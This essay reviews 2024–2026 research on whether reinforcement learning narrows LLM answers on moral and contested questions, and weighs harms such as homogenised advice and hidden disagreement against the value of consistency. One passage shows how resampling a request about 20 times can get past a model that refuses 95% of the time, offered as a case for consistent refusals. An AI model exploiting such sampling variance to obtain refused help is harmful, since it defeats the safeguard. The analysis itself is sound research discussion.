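In *Does LLM Alignment Really Need Diversity?*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) applied reinforcement learning directly to contested moral questions. They expected these questions to benefit from a training method that seeks several good answers, and compared one such method, FlowRL, with four that maximize the reward. A judging model scored each answer against human-written criteria for that dilemma, such as whether the answer weighed the interests of those affected.

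DAPO, one of the reward-maximizing methods, scored highest. It raised Qwen2.5-7B's score on everyday dilemmas from 0.37 to 0.67, while FlowRL raised it to 0.60. High-scoring moral answers also resembled one another more than high-scoring mathematical solutions did. Zhang and colleagues conclude that training for moral reasoning doesn't need a special method to preserve diversity.

The experiment shows that a model can learn to satisfy a fixed idea of good moral reasoning, which could include presenting several views, but not that people need only one such idea. FlowRL scored higher than ordinary GRPO in every test, so the ranking doesn't neatly separate methods that seek diversity from methods that don't. More importantly, each answer is scored separately. If the criteria require the same considerations in every answer, the best answers will look alike, and a set of answers that defends several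 positions gets no credit for doing so.

Other rewards are designed to encourage pluralism. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) trains a small model to include several perspectives in one answer. *Reasoning Boosts Opinion Alignment in LLMs* (2026) uses GRPO to teach a model to predict an individual's political opinions from survey data. Each prediction is scored against that person's own answer, so the reward can be checkable without favouring the majority. In one of its datasets, the method worked less well for people in the political centre and on the right, so a model that can in principle adopt any viewpoint may still represent some people poorly.

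*Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) trains models to match a population's answers. The match carries over, though imperfectly, to new questions of the same kind. But models trained on data from *Family Feud*, a game show about guessing popular survey answers, lost creative ability, so a reward designed to preserve a spread of answers on one task can still damage performance on another.

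### Better stories that resemble each other

People who use a model can also become more alike. In an experiment reported in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity* (Doshi and Hauser, 2024), 293 people wrote eight-sentence stories. Some worked alone, and others could ask GPT-4 for one story idea or up to five. Another 600 people rated the stories without knowing who had received help.

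Access to five ideas from GPT-4 raised ratings of novelty by 8.1% and of usefulness, which here meant suitability for publication, by 9.0%. Less creative writers gained the most, and the most creative gained almost nothing. But stories by writers with access to GPT-4 were more similar to one another, by 0.9 points on a 100-point scale with one idea and 0.7 with five. These increases are larger than they look, because the scores of the unaided stories covered a range of only 8.1 points.

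Doshi and Hauser compare this to a social dilemma, because each writer does better by using the model but readers as a group get less variety. A writer who avoided the model to preserve variety would probably get lower ratings and have little effect on overall variety. *The Hidden Cost of AI-Assisted Creativity*, which they co-wrote for MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, reports that later experiments with tasks such as caption contests also found better individual work and less collective variety.

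De Rooij and Biskjaer (2026), in *Does generative AI make us think alike?*, combined 19 studies of people working with and without AI and found that the work produced with AI was slightly but consistently more similar. The conference version, *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026), reports an effect of 0.334 standard deviations. If the scores follow a bell curve, about 63% of AI-assisted work would be more uniform than the average unassisted work. The effect was larger when people solved a defined problem, such as improving public transport, than when they listed unusual uses for an object.

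There were also signs that the similarity persisted after people stopped using AI, and that it appeared in published essays and art. Dolan (2026), in *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform*, notes that both results rest on only a few studies. Dolan also quotes the researchers as saying that their findings don't show a reduction in creativity, because each person's work can improve while the collection becomes more alike.

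### One adviser for very many people

The strongest argument against narrower answers is that one model can give the same advice to a great many people. If a thousand patients face a dilemma on which physicians split 18 to 7, about 720 will hear one recommendation and 280 the other. If they all consult one model that answers consistently, they will all hear the same recommendation. Chandak and colleagues call this a "deployment monoculture". They point out that patients can now change doctors or get a second opinion, but can do neither by asking the same model again.

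Suppose every adviser has a 10% chance of being wrong about some new treatment. If a thousand patients each consult a different, independent adviser, about 100 get bad advice. If they all consult the same model, there is a 90% chance that none do and a 10% chance that all thousand do. The average harm is the same, but the worst case is much worse. But one fault in one model may be easier to find and correct than a hundred separate mistakes. A developer who tests the model carefully before release could therefore make the uniform system safer, though only for mistakes that a test can identify, and no test can determine whether a patient should value an extra month of life over going home.

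Uniform language and thought threaten humanity's collective wisdom and ability to adapt, according to an opinion paper that Grimmett describes in *AI may be making us think and write more alike*. The effects measured so far are small, so the paper's claim is a forecast of what could happen if they accumulate.

A narrow answer is more harmful when it is stated confidently. Hearing "most people in your position would go, but many would stay" gives someone a reason to think further that "you should go" doesn't. Rewarding a model for accurate confidence would help with the medical facts but not with the patient's priorities.

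Uniform answers can also hide disagreement from the people who supervise AI systems. Companies increasingly use models to label data and judge other models' answers. If a model labels a thousand posts and always gives the majority's verdict, moderators can't tell which posts divided people 60/40, and those posts most need human attention. A new model trained on these labels couldn't learn from them that people disagreed.

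Checking accuracy may not reveal the problem. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) tested how faithfully models applied an organization's way of making decisions. In one area, models that differed greatly on this measure reached the right decision about equally often. An overseer who saw only the decisions could not have told which values each model was applying, and might not find out until an unusual case led the models to different decisions.

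### When the same answer is better

Consistency is valuable to someone seeking advice. If a model recommends surgery on Monday and advises against it on Tuesday, given the same facts, the patient learns only that the recommendation depends on chance. Random variation offers a choice of views only to patients who know to ask several times. A single answer that explains both options is more useful to an individual than two answers that each present one option.

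Chandak and colleagues found that rewording the morally important sentences in their cases changed the models' recommendations less than 9% of the time, while reversing the values at stake changed them 23% of the time. So the models were not just repeating one answer whatever the case said, although they kept the same recommendation in most of the reversed cases.

A related argument is that fairness requires giving two people in the same situation the same advice, whatever their race or religion. Madur tested ten scenarios in three versions each, changing only details such as nationality, age or occupation. DeepSeek-V3.1 changed its verdict between versions in three scenarios with thinking off and in one with thinking on. Thinking reduced such changes in three of the five models and increased them in none, though ten scenarios are too few for a precise estimate. But equal treatment doesn't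 require giving identical advice to people who want different things. For example, a model that told everyone to put career before family would be consistent but would serve many of them badly.

The case for uniformity is clearest for refusals. Suppose a model refuses a request for help with a weapon 95% of the time. Someone who asks 20 times has a 64% chance of getting an answer at least once, because

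1 − 0.95²⁰ = 0.64

When a model decides whether to refuse a request, variety between samples is a weakness that anyone can exploit, so a developer should want as little of it as possible. Predictable refusals also help legitimate users, who can learn what a model will and won't do. But narrowing the range of responses helps only if the model settles on the right one, since a model that always refused harmless medical questions would be equally predictable.

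Finally, some of the lost answers are bad advice. Lake and colleagues found that the replies a chat model left out were mostly unhelpful, and few people would want a model to suggest that they stop taking insulin. But rare advice includes both dangerous mistakes and good ideas that few people have thought of, and training that removes answers because they are rare will remove both. Training can instead remove answers that someone has judged harmful, but the result then depends on that person's judgment.

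### Where the cause matters

Most of these arguments apply regardless of what made the answers narrow. A patient who never hears of an option loses the same thing whether the cause was RLVR, preference tuning or the base model's training text. The benefits of consistent refusals and equal treatment don't depend on the cause either.

A developer who removed RLVR would probably leave much of the problem in place. Much of the evidence in this debate, including Sorensen and colleagues' survey comparisons, Lake and colleagues' Llama 2 study, and Doshi and Hauser's GPT-4 experiment, comes from models that predate RLVR. *The One-Word Census* (2026) cites research that found models' answers had already converged after supervised fine-tuning in the Tülu 3 and Olmo 3 families, as well as work that traces the effect on human writers to the aligned model.

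Two of the arguments against narrowing depend partly on RLVR. One is that training on definite answers teaches a model to treat contested questions as if they had definite answers too. The comparison by Ni and colleagues is the best evidence for this, but it can't separate the effect of the reward from that of imitation. The other argument concerns confident errors. The evidence for it is stronger, because controlled training runs have shown that rewarding only correctness does nothing to keep a model's stated confidence accurate.

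People can describe the problem as society trading broader advice for better mathematics and code only if RLVR causes the narrowing. If earlier training stages cause it, developers can work on broadening the advice without giving up any of the mathematics. Defenders of RLVR also can't credit it with refusals and the removal of dangerous advice, because these come mainly from preference and safety training.

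A direct test would take fairly little extra work. Researchers who train a chat model on mathematics alone, with an imitation-trained copy as a control, could also ask each version to predict how people divide on contested questions. They could then ask each version for advice on the same questions and count how many of the views people actually hold appear in its answers.
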